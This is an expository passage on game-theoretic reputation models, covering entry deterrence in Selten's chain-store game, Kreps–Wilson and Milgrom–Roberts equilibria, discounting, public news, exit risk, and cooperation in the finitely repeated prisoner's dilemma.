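How often the weak incumbent fights depends on the last rival. If a fight raised μ above b, the last rival would stay out, so the weak incumbent would always want to fight. If a fight left μ below b, the last rival would enter, so the weak incumbent would never want to fight. A fight must therefore raise μ to exactly b, which makes the last rival indifferent between entering and staying out.

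The last rival's choice must also leave the weak incumbent indifferent between fighting and not fighting, since a player who strictly preferred one action would not mix. Fighting lowers the incumbent's payoff by 1 now and raises it by *a* later if the last rival stays out. The rival must therefore stay out with probability 1/*a*, so that the expected gain equals the loss.

By Bayes' rule, the reputation after a fight is μ divided by the probability of a fight. Since the new reputation must be b, the probability of a fight is μ/b. The earlier of the two rivals stays out if this probability is more than b, which means if μ is above b². It therefore takes a smaller chance of toughness to deter the earlier rival than to deter the last one.

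The same steps work for any number of rounds. Let n be the number of rounds left, including the current one. The rival stays out if

μ > bⁿ

and enters if μ is below bⁿ. If a rival does enter before the last round, a weak incumbent fights for certain when μ is at least bⁿ⁻¹. Otherwise it fights with probability

q = μ(1 − bⁿ⁻¹) / [(1 − μ)bⁿ⁻¹],

which raises the reputation after a fight to exactly bⁿ⁻¹. In the last round, bⁿ⁻¹ is 1 and the formula gives q = 0. If the incumbent ever accommodates, μ falls to zero, and everyone enters from then on, as in Selten's game.

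A weak incumbent that mixes in an earlier round loses 1 by fighting, so it must expect to gain exactly 1 from later rounds. After the fight, μ equals the next rival's threshold, so that rival stays out with probability 1/a and the incumbent expects to gain 1 from it. Later rivals add nothing to this expected gain. If the next rival enters, the incumbent is again indifferent between fighting and accommodating, and accommodating is worth 0. If the next rival stays out, μ stays the same while the threshold rises, so the rival after that enters, and the incumbent's position is again worth 0.

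### A worked example

Kreps and Wilson trace the equilibrium for b = 1/2 and μ = 0.1. The table covers the case where the incumbent fights every rival that enters, and the last column applies only to rounds with a fight.

| Rounds left | Reputation μ | Rival stays out if μ is above | Weak incumbent would fight with probability | Overall chance of a fight | Rival's choice | μ after a fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
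| 5 | 10% | 3.1% | 1 | 100% | Stays out | 10% |
| 4 | 10% | 6.25% | 7/9 | 80% | Stays out | 12.5% |
| 3 | 10% | 12.5% | 1/3 | 40% | Enters | 25% |
| 2 | 25% | 25% | 1/3 | 50% | Indifferent | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% | Indifferent | 100% |

With five or more rounds left, the incumbent would certainly fight any entrant. With four left, a weak incumbent might accommodate, but the chance of a fight is still 80%, so the rival stays out. With three left, the chance of a fight is only 40%, so the rival enters. A weak incumbent then accommodates two times out of three. If it does, the last two rivals also enter, and it accommodates them too.

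If the incumbent fights, its reputation rises to 25%, and the next rival is indifferent between entering and staying out. If that rival enters and the incumbent fights again, the reputation rises to 50%, and the last rival is indifferent too. If that rival stays out, the reputation remains at 25% because there is no new evidence. This is too low to deter the last rival, which then enters.

In Selten's 20 towns, then, the first 17 rivals stay out. With his payoffs, a weak incumbent expects 5 from each of those towns and 6 from the last three combined, for a total of 91. Without the rivals' 10% doubt, it would get 40.

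Nobody enters in those 17 towns, so the incumbent doesn't fight anyone. Its reputation, μ, stays at 10% until the 18th rival arrives, and the incumbent builds it only in the last few rounds. The earlier rivals think the incumbent is probably weak, but they stay out because both types would fight. The weak incumbent would fight because giving way would reduce its reputation to zero. With ten rounds left, for example, it would lose 1 by fighting an entrant but keep the next six rivals out, which is worth 9.

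### How small can the doubt be?

With b = 1/2, halving the prior adds one more rival at the end of the game who enters or might enter. If the rivals think there is one chance in a thousand that the incumbent is tough, they stay out for certain while more than ten rounds remain, however long the game is. At one chance in a million, about 20 rounds must remain, so in Selten's 20-rival game only the first rival would be certain to stay out.

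The payoffs of entry also matter, and deterrence in the example is strong partly because b is 1/2. If b is instead 0.9, a rival gains 0.9 when the incumbent accommodates and loses only 0.1 when the incumbent fights. A 10% chance of toughness then deters rivals for certain only when at least 22 rounds remain, so even the first of Selten's 20 rivals would enter.

Kreps and Wilson point out that if μ is positive, however small, the weak incumbent's average payoff per round approaches a, the payoff from having no rivals, as the number of rounds grows without limit. This is because only a limited number of rivals at the end of the game ever enter, and their share of the total shrinks toward zero. If μ is zero, the average payoff is 0.

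This jump comes from holding μ fixed while the game gets longer. In a game with a fixed number of rounds N, a prior below bᴺ gives a weak incumbent no benefit, just as in Selten's analysis. A tiny doubt can therefore matter a lot in a long game but little in a short one. The result also requires a reasonably patient incumbent and rivals who learn about the incumbent only from its conduct. *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals* (2026) shows that news from other sources can prevent full deterrence even over a very long horizon.

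### Is this the only equilibrium?

The game has another Nash equilibrium, in which the incumbent plans to fight every entrant, even in the last round, and nobody ever enters. Sequential equilibrium excludes this because a weak incumbent would not fight in the last round.

Other sequential equilibria exist, such as the earlier two-round example, but Kreps and Wilson exclude them by requiring "plausible" beliefs, under which a fight never makes the incumbent look weaker. With such beliefs, a tough incumbent always fights, because fighting gives it a higher immediate payoff and never makes later rivals more likely to enter. Any concession therefore shows that the incumbent is weak, and Selten's induction applies to the rest of the game.

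The same condition limits how many rivals can enter. A rival enters only if the chance of a fight is at most b, so each fight multiplies μ by at least 1/b. If b = 1/2 and μ starts at 10%, each fight at least doubles μ, and three fights raise it to at least 80%, which keeps every later rival out. An incumbent that always fights therefore meets at most three entrants, whether the game has 20 rounds or 2,000. A weak incumbent can copy this policy, so its average payoff in a long game must be close to a.

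With plausible beliefs, equilibrium play is unique except at the few priors that equal one of the thresholds bⁿ, where a rival is indifferent. Off-path beliefs can still vary a little. If the incumbent in the example gives way with five rounds left, when it was supposed to fight, the equilibrium still holds as long as the incumbent's reputation falls below 1/16, the next rival's threshold.

It makes no difference whether the incumbent meets 20 rivals once each or one rival 20 times, as long as the rival has no hidden type of its own. Little changes if the two sides move simultaneously in each round. A weak incumbent then does worse in the current round by fighting than by accommodating, whatever the rival does, but it still fights in every round until near the end.

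### When the rivals know the incumbent is weak

Milgrom and Roberts reached similar conclusions with a different kind of uncertainty. Their incumbent normally loses money by fighting in any one town, and only the incumbent knows how much. There is also a small chance that it follows a fixed rule of always fighting, and another that it always shares. Rivals also differ in how much they could earn elsewhere.

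Because of these private differences, no one needs to randomize. At each stage, an incumbent fights if its cost of fighting is below some cut-off, which is higher when more towns remain. Rivals can't see this cost, so they are unsure whether the incumbent will fight, even though each kind of incumbent has a definite plan. Milgrom and Roberts prove that the sequential equilibrium of their model is unique, without adding a condition on plausible beliefs. Their committed fighter never shares, so an incumbent that shares even once can't be a committed fighter. The only effect of the possibility that the incumbent always shares is to encourage some rival to test it early.

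Suppose an incumbent always fights, and every rival can earn at least three quarters as much elsewhere as it would from entering without a fight. If rivals initially believe there is about a one in a thousand chance that the incumbent is committed to fighting, at most 4 of them enter. The limit is 9 at one in a million and 14 at one in a billion, no matter how many towns there are.

Milgrom and Roberts's most surprising result is that deterrence can work even when all the rivals know that the incumbent is weak. Selten's induction requires the incumbent's weakness to be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. They give an example with two rivals and three equally likely situations.

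| Situation | Incumbent's behaviour | Does the later rival know the incumbent's type? |
|---|---|---|
| Predator | Always fights | No |
| Unrecognised | Weak, chooses freely | No |
| Recognised | Weak, chooses freely | Yes |

The earlier rival always knows which situation it is in. The incumbent knows its own type but not whether the later rival knows it. A weak incumbent earns 1 in a town that no rival enters, 0 if it shares the market and −0.2 if it fights. A rival earns 0.8 if it stays out, 1 if it enters and the incumbent shares, and 0 if it enters and the incumbent fights.

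Suppose the earlier rival enters against a weak incumbent. If the incumbent shares, the later rival learns that the incumbent is weak and enters too, so the incumbent earns 0 in total. If the incumbent fights, it loses 0.2. A later rival that doesn't know the incumbent's type still sees an even chance that it is a predator, expects only 0.5 from entering, and stays out. A later rival that knows the incumbent is weak enters. The incumbent thinks these two cases are equally likely, so it expects −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3 from fighting. It therefore fights, and the earlier rival, foreseeing this, stays out.

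This happens even when both rivals know that the incumbent is weak and the earlier one knows that the later one knows. The incumbent, though, can't tell whether the later rival has recognised its weakness. Kreps and Wilson credit Milgrom with this point and add that common knowledge is a very strong assumption for any real situation. Selten's result therefore looks more like a special case than a general objection to deterrence.

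Milgrom and Roberts argue that courts and economists in antitrust cases should not dismiss a charge of predatory pricing because such pricing would be irrational, if the firm serves several markets that potential rivals might regard as similar. They mention the "fighting ships" that shipping lines used against new competitors in the early twentieth century, and IBM's pricing against firms that made equipment for use with its computers. They acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether the shipping lines were trying to deter later rivals. In their model, an effective threat rarely has to be carried out, so a lack of price wars would not show that rivals were free to enter.

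### Can deterrence work without a hidden type?

Rosenthal had proposed a different solution a year earlier. He argued that players should treat each other's later moves as uncertain, even when they know everyone's payoffs, and that mistakes should be less likely when they would reduce a player's payoff more. In Selten's game, the last rival might see a small chance that the chain will fight by mistake. The rival has a little less to gain from entering, so it is a little less certain to enter. The chain then wastes less by fighting in the previous town, so it is more likely to fight there. Under suitable assumptions, the doubts grow at each step back from the last town, and many early rivals stay out.

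Rosenthal calculated the probabilities in a different game, where two players take turns deciding whether to continue or stop. Under standard backward induction, the first player stops at once. Rosenthal assumed that the last player stops, which is the better choice, with probability 0.9. The player before then stops with probability 0.78. The chance of continuing rises at earlier moves and reaches 1 before the calculation gets back to the first. Kreps and Wilson agreed that the paradox comes from assuming too much knowledge, but objected that his players' doubts about each other were ad hoc. They admitted that their own assumptions about what the rivals know were also ad hoc.

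Trockel kept complete information and changed the order of moves. In his version, the chain decides how it would respond to entry before the rival chooses whether to enter, and the rival doesn't see that decision. The rival therefore has imperfect information, although it still knows all the payoffs. Trockel argues that this game represents Selten's story equally well. The chain's decision has no effect unless the rival enters, so the chain may as well make it in advance.

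Under the new order, the rival enters if it believes the chain has decided to accommodate and stays out if it believes the chain has decided to fight. When the rival stays out, the chain loses nothing by having decided to fight. Both outcomes are sequential equilibria of the one-town game. Over 20 towns, a rival that has seen the chain fight several times can reasonably conclude that the players are in the equilibrium where the chain fights. A reputation here is an expectation about which equilibrium the players are in, and the rivals learn nothing about the chain's payoffs. Mailath and Samuelson call this looser meaning of reputation interpretive.

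Trockel concedes that the equilibrium with fighting fails Selten's stricter test, perfection, which requires a strategy to remain optimal when the other players occasionally make mistakes. If a rival might enter by accident, the chain expects to earn more by deciding to accommodate than by deciding to fight. In the original story, the chain can also choose again after it sees the rival's shop open, and it would then rather share the market. Moving the decision earlier removes the step on which Selten's induction depends. Trockel's version is therefore a better fit for a firm that can't easily revise its response.

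### Where does the tough type come from?

Deterrence in Kreps and Wilson's model depends entirely on the rivals believing from the start that a tough type is possible. Kreps and Wilson admit that they "loaded the deck" by making a reputation so easy to destroy, because this fragility makes it so valuable to protect. They also suspect that a theorist could get almost any outcome in a long game by choosing the right small initial doubt, and that game theory provides no basis for choosing one.

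Milgrom and Roberts suggested that a tough firm might be an ordinary one that had committed itself to fighting. Kreps and Wilson mentioned work on how firms could do this, for example by building extra capacity. Adolph and Wolfstetter (1996), in *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, asked whether a rational firm would choose such a commitment. In their model, the incumbent has a small chance, below b, of being able to bind itself at the start to a complete plan for every town. Rivals receive a signal of the plan that is almost always accurate. Otherwise, the game is the same as Kreps and Wilson's.

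With these changes, every rival enters again and the incumbent never fights. To see why, suppose the committed firm planned to fight in some towns, and consider the last of them. Every later rival will enter anyway, so a weak firm has no reason to fight in that town. The committed firm would plan to fight there only if its plan was certain to keep that town's rival out, since otherwise it would do better to drop the fight. But if the plan did keep that rival out, a weak firm would copy the committed one in every earlier town to get the same benefit. The rivals would then learn nothing from those towns, so that rival would still think the chance of facing a committed firm was below b and would enter, which contradicts the assumption that it stays out.

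The signal doesn't help, because it is occasionally wrong. In equilibrium, the rivals have worked out which plan a committed firm would choose, so if the signal indicates a different plan, they attribute the difference to error. Switching to a tougher plan would therefore not change the rivals' beliefs about the firm. Adolph and Wolfstetter consider only definite plans, and note that allowing the firm to commit to a random one might restore other equilibria.

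Their result does not affect a firm that is tough by nature, because such a firm would fight whether or not fighting deterred anyone. But the result does mean that a firm's ability to commit to fighting is not enough to explain why rivals should fear it, unless they can see the commitment clearly or have some other reason to think it would fight.

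## When is a reputation worth what it costs?

The weak incumbent in Kreps and Wilson's game valued a profit ten rounds away as much as one today. With enough rounds ahead, the gain from keeping rivals out was bound to exceed the cost of a price war. It is harder to tell whether a price war is worthwhile for a player who discounts future profits or may not be around to earn them.

### The basic condition

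Acting tough today pays only if

cost today < δ × (value of the future with the reputation − value of the future without it).

In the chain-store game, a fight costs the weak incumbent 1. If it gives way instead, every later rival enters and it earns 0 from then on. The most a fight could achieve is to keep out all later rivals forever. That would bring in a per round from the next round onwards, which is worth δa/(1 − δ) today. Fighting can therefore pay only if

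δa/(1 − δ) > 1, or equivalently δ > 1/(1 + a).

With a = 9, δ has to be above 0.1. With Selten's payoffs, where a = 1.5, it has to be above 0.4.

δ covers the time between one encounter and the next, so it depends on how often rivals arrive. At an interest rate of 5% a year, δ is about 0.95 if a new rival arrives every year, which easily meets both requirements. If one arrives only every 20 years, δ is 0.38, and a chain store with Selten's payoffs should share the market. Milgrom and Roberts likewise find that a firm will bear a higher cost for a reputation it can use more often.

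They also allow for rivals with such poor alternatives that they would enter even if they were certain to face a fight. Suppose a fraction r of rivals are like this. An incumbent with a perfect reputation for toughness then still has to fight that fraction of the time, and in the notation used here the condition becomes

δ(1 − r) > 1/(1 + a).

With Selten's payoffs, a reputation is worth building at r = 0.3 only if δ exceeds 0.57. At r = 0.6 no δ is high enough, because the incumbent would gain 1.5 in 40% of rounds and lose 1 in the other 60%, so even a perfect reputation would earn it nothing on average.

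Milgrom and Roberts call their condition necessary for any reputation building. In their model it is also nearly sufficient, because almost every incumbent that meets it will fight an early entrant when enough towns remain.

### Three ranges of patience

The basic condition determines whether a fight could ever be profitable. How the game unfolds also depends on how many rivals a fight must deter to make up for the loss it causes. Kreps and Wilson distinguish three cases.

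| Discount factor | With a = 1.5 | With a = 9 | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/(1 + a) | Below 0.4 | Below 0.1 | A weak incumbent gives way to the first entrant |
| Between 1/(1 + a) and 1/a | 0.4 to 0.67 | 0.1 to 0.11 | Early rivals stay out, but play near the end is more complicated |
| Above 1/a | Above 0.67 | Above 0.11 | Same as without discounting, except for how often indifferent rivals enter |

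Without discounting, an indifferent rival stays out with probability 1/a, which gives the incumbent an expected gain that exactly offsets its loss from the last fight. With discounting, that gain is worth less because it comes a round later, so the rival has to stay out with probability 1/(δa). A probability cannot exceed 1, so this works only if δ is at least 1/a, meaning that the discounted gain from deterring a single rival is at least as large as the loss from a fight.

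If a = 1.5 and δ = 0.5, deterring only the next rival is worth 0.75 to the incumbent, which is less than it loses by fighting. Fighting can still be worthwhile if it deters at least the next two, which are worth 1.125 together. With many rounds left, a weak incumbent would fight any entrant, so nobody enters. Towards the end, a rival's choice depends on what happened in the previous few rounds as well as on μ.

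When δ is below 1/(1 + a), the types separate as in Spence's model. Only a tough incumbent fights, so one fight proves that it is tough. A weak incumbent would lose more by fighting than it would gain from being thought tough. Rivals enter whenever μ is below b, no matter how many rounds remain.

### How much reputation is enough?

So far the calculation has used only the incumbent's payoffs. The rivals' payoffs determine how strong a reputation has to be before it has any effect. Suppose a rival gains k from entering if the incumbent shares the market and loses c if the incumbent fights. In the last round only a tough incumbent fights, so the rival expects (1 − μ)k − μc from entering, and it stays out if

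μ > k/(c + k).

Kreps and Wilson's b is this fraction, with k = b and c = 1 − b. μ has to be above 50% if the rival's possible gain equals its possible loss, above 10% if the loss is nine times the gain, and above 90% if the gain is nine times the loss.

The formula k/(c + k) does not include the incumbent's stakes. An incumbent with a reputation of 40% cannot keep out a last rival that has as much to gain as to lose from entering, even if the monopoly is worth a thousand times the cost of a fight. Earlier rivals are easier to deter, but how many stay out also depends on k/(c + k).

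### When news wears a reputation down

In these models, rivals learn about the incumbent only from how it responds to entry. In practice, they might also study its accounts or talk to its former employees. If the incumbent is really weak, this information will tend to lower its reputation, even while it behaves exactly as a tough firm would.

Raising μ with a few fights may not keep every later rival out. Hu (2013), in *Reputation in the Presence of Noisy Exogenous Learning*, points out that news can lower μ again during the quiet rounds between fights. Another rival then enters, and the cycle can repeat without end, even if the incumbent fights every time.

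In *Reputation and exogenous private learning*, Wiseman (2009) studied a chain-store game with no last round, in which rivals receive a signal each round that correctly identifies the incumbent's type with some fixed probability. He showed that the signals do limited damage if they are noisy enough, since a patient weak incumbent is still sure to earn more than the 0 it would get by always sharing the market. Hu derived a higher guarantee for the same game. With Selten's payoffs and signals that are right 60% of the time, a very patient incumbent can count on an average of at least 0.04 per round by Wiseman's formula and 1.21 by Hu's, compared with 1.5 if no rival ever entered. Hu's guarantee disappears when the signals are right about 72% of the time.

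Hu's formula also distinguishes the one-time loss of building a reputation from the ongoing loss caused by rivals learning from news. The one-time loss matters less as the incumbent becomes more patient, but patience does not reduce the effect of the rivals' learning, because that learning continues for as long as the game does.

An incumbent guaranteed at least 1.21 might still get the full 1.5. In *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals*, Francesc Dilmé and Aaron Kolb work out what the incumbent actually gets in a version of the game with a last round.

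### Deterrence with public news

In this model, the normal incumbent earns v when a rival stays out, 0 when it shares the market and −x when it fights. The tough type always fights. The rivals' payoffs are k and c, as before. At the end of each round, everyone sees a random signal whose distribution depends on the incumbent's type but not on anyone's actions. Some signals are almost conclusive evidence of the incumbent's type, but none is fully conclusive.

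Dilmé and Kolb solve the game backwards from the last round. At each stage there is a reputation, M, at which a fight is just worth its cost. That is, if a fight leaves the incumbent with a reputation of M, the profits it can then expect, allowing for the news still to come, have a present value of exactly x. As in Kreps and Wilson's game, the normal incumbent fights any entrant if μ is at least M, and otherwise fights just often enough for a fight to raise μ to M. The overall chance of a fight is then μ/M, so the rival enters if

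μ < M × k/(c + k)

and stays out if μ is above that level. Without news, a patient incumbent in Kreps and Wilson's game has M = bⁿ⁻¹ with n rounds left, and this gives their threshold of bⁿ.

M is lower when more rounds remain, because the incumbent has longer to benefit from a reputation. In one example, k = c, δ = 0.95 and a fight costs five times the profit from a quiet round (x = 5v). Even if a fight convinced everyone that the incumbent was tough, the incumbent would need six quiet rounds afterwards to recover the cost. So in the last six rounds, the normal incumbent never fights, and a rival enters whenever μ is below one half.

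News removes the need for rivals to randomize. It moves μ by an unpredictable amount every round, so μ almost never lands exactly on a rival's cutoff. The outcome is unique unless the prior equals the first rival's cutoff.

As the game gets longer, the cutoff for the first rival keeps falling. It may fall to zero, so that any doubt, however small, keeps out early rivals if the game is long enough. Dilmé and Kolb call this full deterrence, and Kreps and Wilson found it in the game without news. The cutoff may instead level off above zero. An incumbent whose reputation starts below that level then fails to deter even the first rival, no matter how many rounds follow. In a very long game of this kind, rivals enter against a normal incumbent in almost every round.

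### What a fight buys

Full deterrence occurs if and only if the cost of a fight, x, is at or below a threshold. The threshold depends on how long the effect of one fight lasts.

After a fight raises μ to M, rivals stay out until news has brought μ down to their cutoff, which is lower than M by a factor of k/(c + k). When reputations are small, this means that news has to divide the odds that the incumbent is tough by (c + k)/k. If k = c, it has to halve them. Let τ be the number of rounds this takes, with the next rival entering in round τ. The incumbent then enjoys τ − 1 quiet rounds. Once a rival enters, the normal incumbent can expect nothing more, since it does no better by fighting than by giving way, and giving way is worth 0. The highest cost that a fight can repay is therefore

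δ × E[(1 − δ^(τ−1))/(1 − δ)] × v,

which is the expected present value of receiving v in each of the τ − 1 quiet rounds. Without news, τ would be infinite and this would equal δv/(1 − δ), the limit in the basic condition.

With news, the threshold approaches

v(E[τ] − 1)

as δ approaches 1. This is finite, because the average time that news takes to wear down an undeserved reputation is finite and does not depend on the incumbent's patience. A more patient incumbent cares more about distant profits, but a fight today has little effect on them.

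If the cost of fighting is above the threshold, deterrence fails only for incumbents with low reputations. When the rivals' cutoff is higher, it takes more bad news to undo the effect of a fight. The cutoff therefore stops falling at the level where that effect lasts just long enough for the incumbent to recover the cost of the fight.

Dilmé and Kolb also show how to estimate E[τ]. The calculation uses the logarithm of the odds, because each signal then adds or subtracts an amount that does not depend on the current reputation. Let D be the average fall per round when the incumbent is normal. Statisticians know D as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how easy it is to tell two distributions apart. Then

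E[τ] = (log[(c + k)/k] + average overshoot) / D,

where the overshoot is how far past the cutoff the last piece of bad news takes the log odds.

Suppose the signals are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and their mean is 0 if the incumbent is normal and 1 if it is tough. Then D is 1/(2σ²). With k = c, the logarithm is log 2, or about 0.69, so E[τ] is at least 1.39σ² even if we ignore the overshoot. A fight that costs 5v needs an E[τ] above 6, which any σ above about 2.1 guarantees. With that much noise, an incumbent that is patient enough achieves full deterrence.

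Dilmé and Kolb's upper limit on the overshoot gives a bound in the other direction. The table shows both bounds for a very patient incumbent with k = c.

| Standard deviation of the news | Highest cost compatible with full deterrence |
|---|---|
| 1 | Between 0.4v and 2.4v |
| 1.5 | Between 2.1v and 4.9v |
| 2.1 | Between 5.1v and 8.9v |
| 3 | Between 11.5v and 16.6v |
| 10 | Between 138v and 154v |

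With a standard deviation of 1.5, full deterrence narrowly fails when a fight costs 5v. At that cost, the two bounds leave the outcome undetermined for standard deviations between about 1.5 and 2.1. A standard approximation for the overshoot puts the dividing line near 1.7.

### Why a large gain is not enough

A large gap between the value of being believed and the loss from acting tough is necessary for building a reputation, but not sufficient. In the case with a standard deviation of 1.5, if δ is 0.999, keeping rivals out forever would be worth 999v, about 200 times what the incumbent loses in a fight. Yet a normal incumbent with a low enough reputation cannot deter even the first rival. Pei (2023), in *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records*, finds a similar failure when firms can cheaply erase their records. The firms still have reason to build a reputation for quality, but over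 a long enough lifespan they earn little more than the minimum they could guarantee themselves.

Full deterrence is still possible if rivals have enough to lose from a fight. Suppose the news is just as accurate, but a rival loses nine times as much from a fight as it gains from sharing. News then has to divide the odds by ten instead of two to undo the effect of a fight, which takes more than ten rounds on average. A patient incumbent can now accept a loss of at least 9.4v from a fight, so a loss of 5v no longer prevents full deterrence.

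A small improvement in the accuracy of news can help a normal incumbent, although a large enough one hurts it. In the limit where signals reveal the type, the outcome approaches that of a single encounter. To see how a small improvement can help, suppose a moderately bad signal would bring in the next rival. A more accurate source might split that signal into two, one very bad and the other not quite bad enough to bring the rival in. The incumbent is then less likely to face entry in the next round, and if it is impatient, this can matter more than the faster loss of reputation later.

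News helps the rivals, who can avoid some fights and enter some markets they would otherwise have left alone. The firms' combined profits can still fall. Dilmé and Kolb consider the case where full deterrence would hold without news but fails with it. They find that a normal incumbent then loses more than the rivals gain whenever a monopoly earns more than an entrant does from sharing the market (v > k). Customers may gain if entry or price wars lower prices.

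If a game has no last round and the basic condition holds, an equilibrium with full deterrence exists however accurate the news is, because rivals can expect even a normal incumbent to fight. Other equilibria may exist too, so Wiseman and Hu, who study such games, look for a payoff that the incumbent is guaranteed in every equilibrium. For a patient incumbent with k = c, x = 5v and a standard deviation of 3, Hu's guarantee is about 0.52v per round. In Dilmé and Kolb's game, the same incumbent's average payoff approaches v as the number of rounds grows.

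### When the game may end early

A reputation is also worth less if its owner may not survive to use it. A long price war could bankrupt the incumbent, or a rival that gains a foothold could eventually replace it. In *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit*, Luo (2025) studies games in which the players' actions affect the chance that the game ends permanently. Because the game might end, future payoffs count for less even to a player who does not otherwise discount them, and the audience may not have time to learn anything.

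In Luo's version of the chain-store game, the incumbent earns 2 if the rival stays out, 1 if it shares the market and 0 if it fights, and it collects only if it survives the round. The game has no fixed last round. If the incumbent has a 95% chance of surviving each round without entry, permanent deterrence is worth 38 in total. If it has a 10% chance of surviving a price war, fighting to secure that deterrence is worth 3.8.

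Whether 3.8 is enough to justify fighting depends on how dangerous it is to share the market. If the incumbent shares in every round and survives each one with probability s, it can expect a total of s/(1 − s). This is 9 at s = 0.9, so it should share, but only 1 at s = 0.5, so it should fight. Sharing becomes the better choice above about s = 0.79. The risk of elimination can therefore strengthen or weaken a reputation, depending on whether sharing or fighting is more likely to eliminate the incumbent.

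Luo shows that when fighting is the better choice in this comparison, the incumbent always fights and no rival ever enters. This result assumes that rivals with the same belief about the incumbent's type act the same way, whatever happened earlier.

Suppose the incumbent has only a 1% chance of surviving entry, whether it fights or shares. Fighting to secure permanent deterrence is worth 0.38. Sharing is worth only about 0.01 if later rivals all enter, so the incumbent should fight. In another equilibrium, however, the first rival enters and a normal incumbent shares. If the incumbent survives, later rivals stay out because they expect it to fight from then on. Sharing is now worth 1% of 39, or 0.39, which is slightly better than fighting. The incumbent therefore shares with the first rival and almost certainly disappears, although permanent deterrence would have been worth 38.

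Luo proves that payoffs close to zero can arise in this way no matter how valuable deterrence would be. The extra condition excludes such equilibria because once an incumbent has shared, rivals know it is certainly normal and would have to enter in every later round. Luo thinks these equilibria may be pathological, since they reward the incumbent for revealing its weakness. But excluding them makes the case for deterrence in these games depend on an assumption about how rivals treat history, as well as on the incumbent's payoffs and patience.

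## Why would a self-interested player earn trust, and when does it betray?

A store that looks tough gains at its rivals' expense, while a borrower who looks honest can get a loan that benefits both sides. But the loan also gives the borrower something to steal, so the lender has to judge whether a borrower with a good record intends to keep repaying or is waiting to steal a larger one.

### Cooperation with a known last round

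In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In each cell below, Row's payoff comes first.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 1, 1 | −0.2, 1.2 |
| Row defects | 1.2, −0.2 | 0, 0 |

In the prisoners' dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If they play a fixed number of rounds, Selten's induction applies, and both defect in every round. But in experiments, people often cooperate for a while. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) examines whether self-interested players could do the same.

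They supposed that Column sees a small probability μ that Row follows a fixed rule called tit-for-tat, which is to cooperate in the first round and then copy Column's previous move. Otherwise Row is normal. Column is normal too, and Row knows it. Unlike a store that always fights every entrant, a tit-for-tat player rewards cooperation and punishes defection, so Column has a reason to cooperate with it.

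Suppose there are three rounds, no discounting, and μ = 1/4. The following behaviour is an equilibrium.

| Round | Tit-for-tat Row | Normal Row | Column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| 2 | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates |
| 3 | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |

A normal player defects in round three because there are no later rounds. In round two, a normal Row knows that Column will defect in round three whatever Row does, so it takes 1.2 now instead of 1.

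Column's choice in round two is less obvious. Both types of Row cooperated in round one, so μ is still 1/4. If Column cooperates again, a tit-for-tat Row gives it 1 now and 1.2 in the last round, when Column defects on a partner who is still cooperating. A normal Row gives it −0.2 now and nothing later. Column therefore expects

1/4 × 2.2 + 3/4 × (−0.2) = 0.4.

Defecting in round two would earn 1.2 against a tit-for-tat Row and 0 against a normal one, with no payoff afterward, so the expected payoff would be only 0.3.

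A normal Row can earn 1 by cooperating in round one and then 1.2 by betraying Column, for a total of 2.2. If Row defected at once, it would earn 1.2 and prove that it is normal, and both players would defect after that.

Column expects 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 from cooperating in round one. If it defects instead, it gets 1.2, and both types of Row defect in round two. Column could then cooperate in round two, losing 0.2, so that a tit-for-tat Row cooperates again, which gives Column a 1/4 chance of 1.2 in the last round. The net gain is 0.1, for a total of 1.3, so cooperating in round one is still better.

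The same behaviour is an equilibrium for any μ above 1/6. In round two, Row betrays Column three times out of four. Column still ends up with 0.8, instead of the 0 it would get if it had known from the start that Row was normal.

### Why the number of defections stays small

If more rounds are added at the beginning of this game, both players cooperate in all of them. With μ = 1/4 and 100 rounds, there is an equilibrium in which a normal Row cooperates in 98 rounds and Column in 99.

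Other equilibria exist, but Kreps and colleagues prove that in all of them the number of rounds with any defection has a limit that does not depend on the length of the game. Column can always cooperate until Row first defects, and defect from then on. With n rounds left, this earns n against a tit-for-tat Row and loses at most 0.2 against a normal one, so Column can guarantee an expected payoff of at least μn − 0.2. A normal Row who copies tit-for-tat earns almost as much as Column, because Row answers every defection except possibly one in the last round. The value of being taken for tit-for-tat therefore grows with n, while a defection that reveals Row as normal earns at most 1.2.

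With these payoffs and μ = 1/4, the proof implies that a normal Row plays tit-for-tat while 15 or more rounds remain. Column may still defect occasionally during those rounds, but it loses by doing so, which limits how often it defects. At most 46 rounds contain a defection, however long the game lasts. If μ is 1%, the proof guarantees Row's tit-for-tat play only while more than 322 rounds remain. Kreps and colleagues acknowledge that their limits are loose, and in the equilibrium above, players defect only in the last two rounds.

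Column may even know that Row is normal, like the rivals in Milgrom and Roberts's example. If Row isn't sure that Column knows this, Row still plays tit-for-tat until near the end, and Column pretends to be deceived because doing so brings many rounds of cooperation.

The results depend on which type Column thinks Row might be. Suppose that instead of following tit-for-tat, Row might enjoy mutual cooperation, so that it would rather cooperate with a cooperator than defect. If Column is known to be normal, this possibility changes nothing, because Column will defect in the last round, a Row that enjoys mutual cooperation will then defect too, and the induction goes through as before. If each player thinks the other might enjoy cooperating, Kreps and colleagues find an equilibrium with cooperation until the last few rounds, but they cannot rule out other equilibria without such cooperation.

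A small doubt has a similar effect in the centipede game, analysed by Rosenthal, in which two players take turns choosing whether to continue or stop. Suppose the player who stops takes 80% of a pot and leaves 20% to the other, and each decision to continue doubles the pot. A player who expects the other to stop next should stop first, since 20% of the doubled pot is only half of 80% of the present one. But if there is more than a one in seven chance that the other will continue, the player does better to continue and stop at their next turn, when the pot is four times as large. Wolitzky notes that a small chance that each player is committed to continuing is enough to keep normal players continuing until near the end.

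### When an adviser cashes in

A normal Row betrays Column when too little of the game is left to make cooperation worthwhile. In many relationships, the stakes also change between encounters, and a player may wait for a large prize before betraying the other. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies this problem for people who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain. An adviser, for example, may be a friend who wants the client to do well or an enemy who wants the client to do badly. An adviser becomes credible only by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information, and an enemy may do this for a time to exploit the client's trust later.

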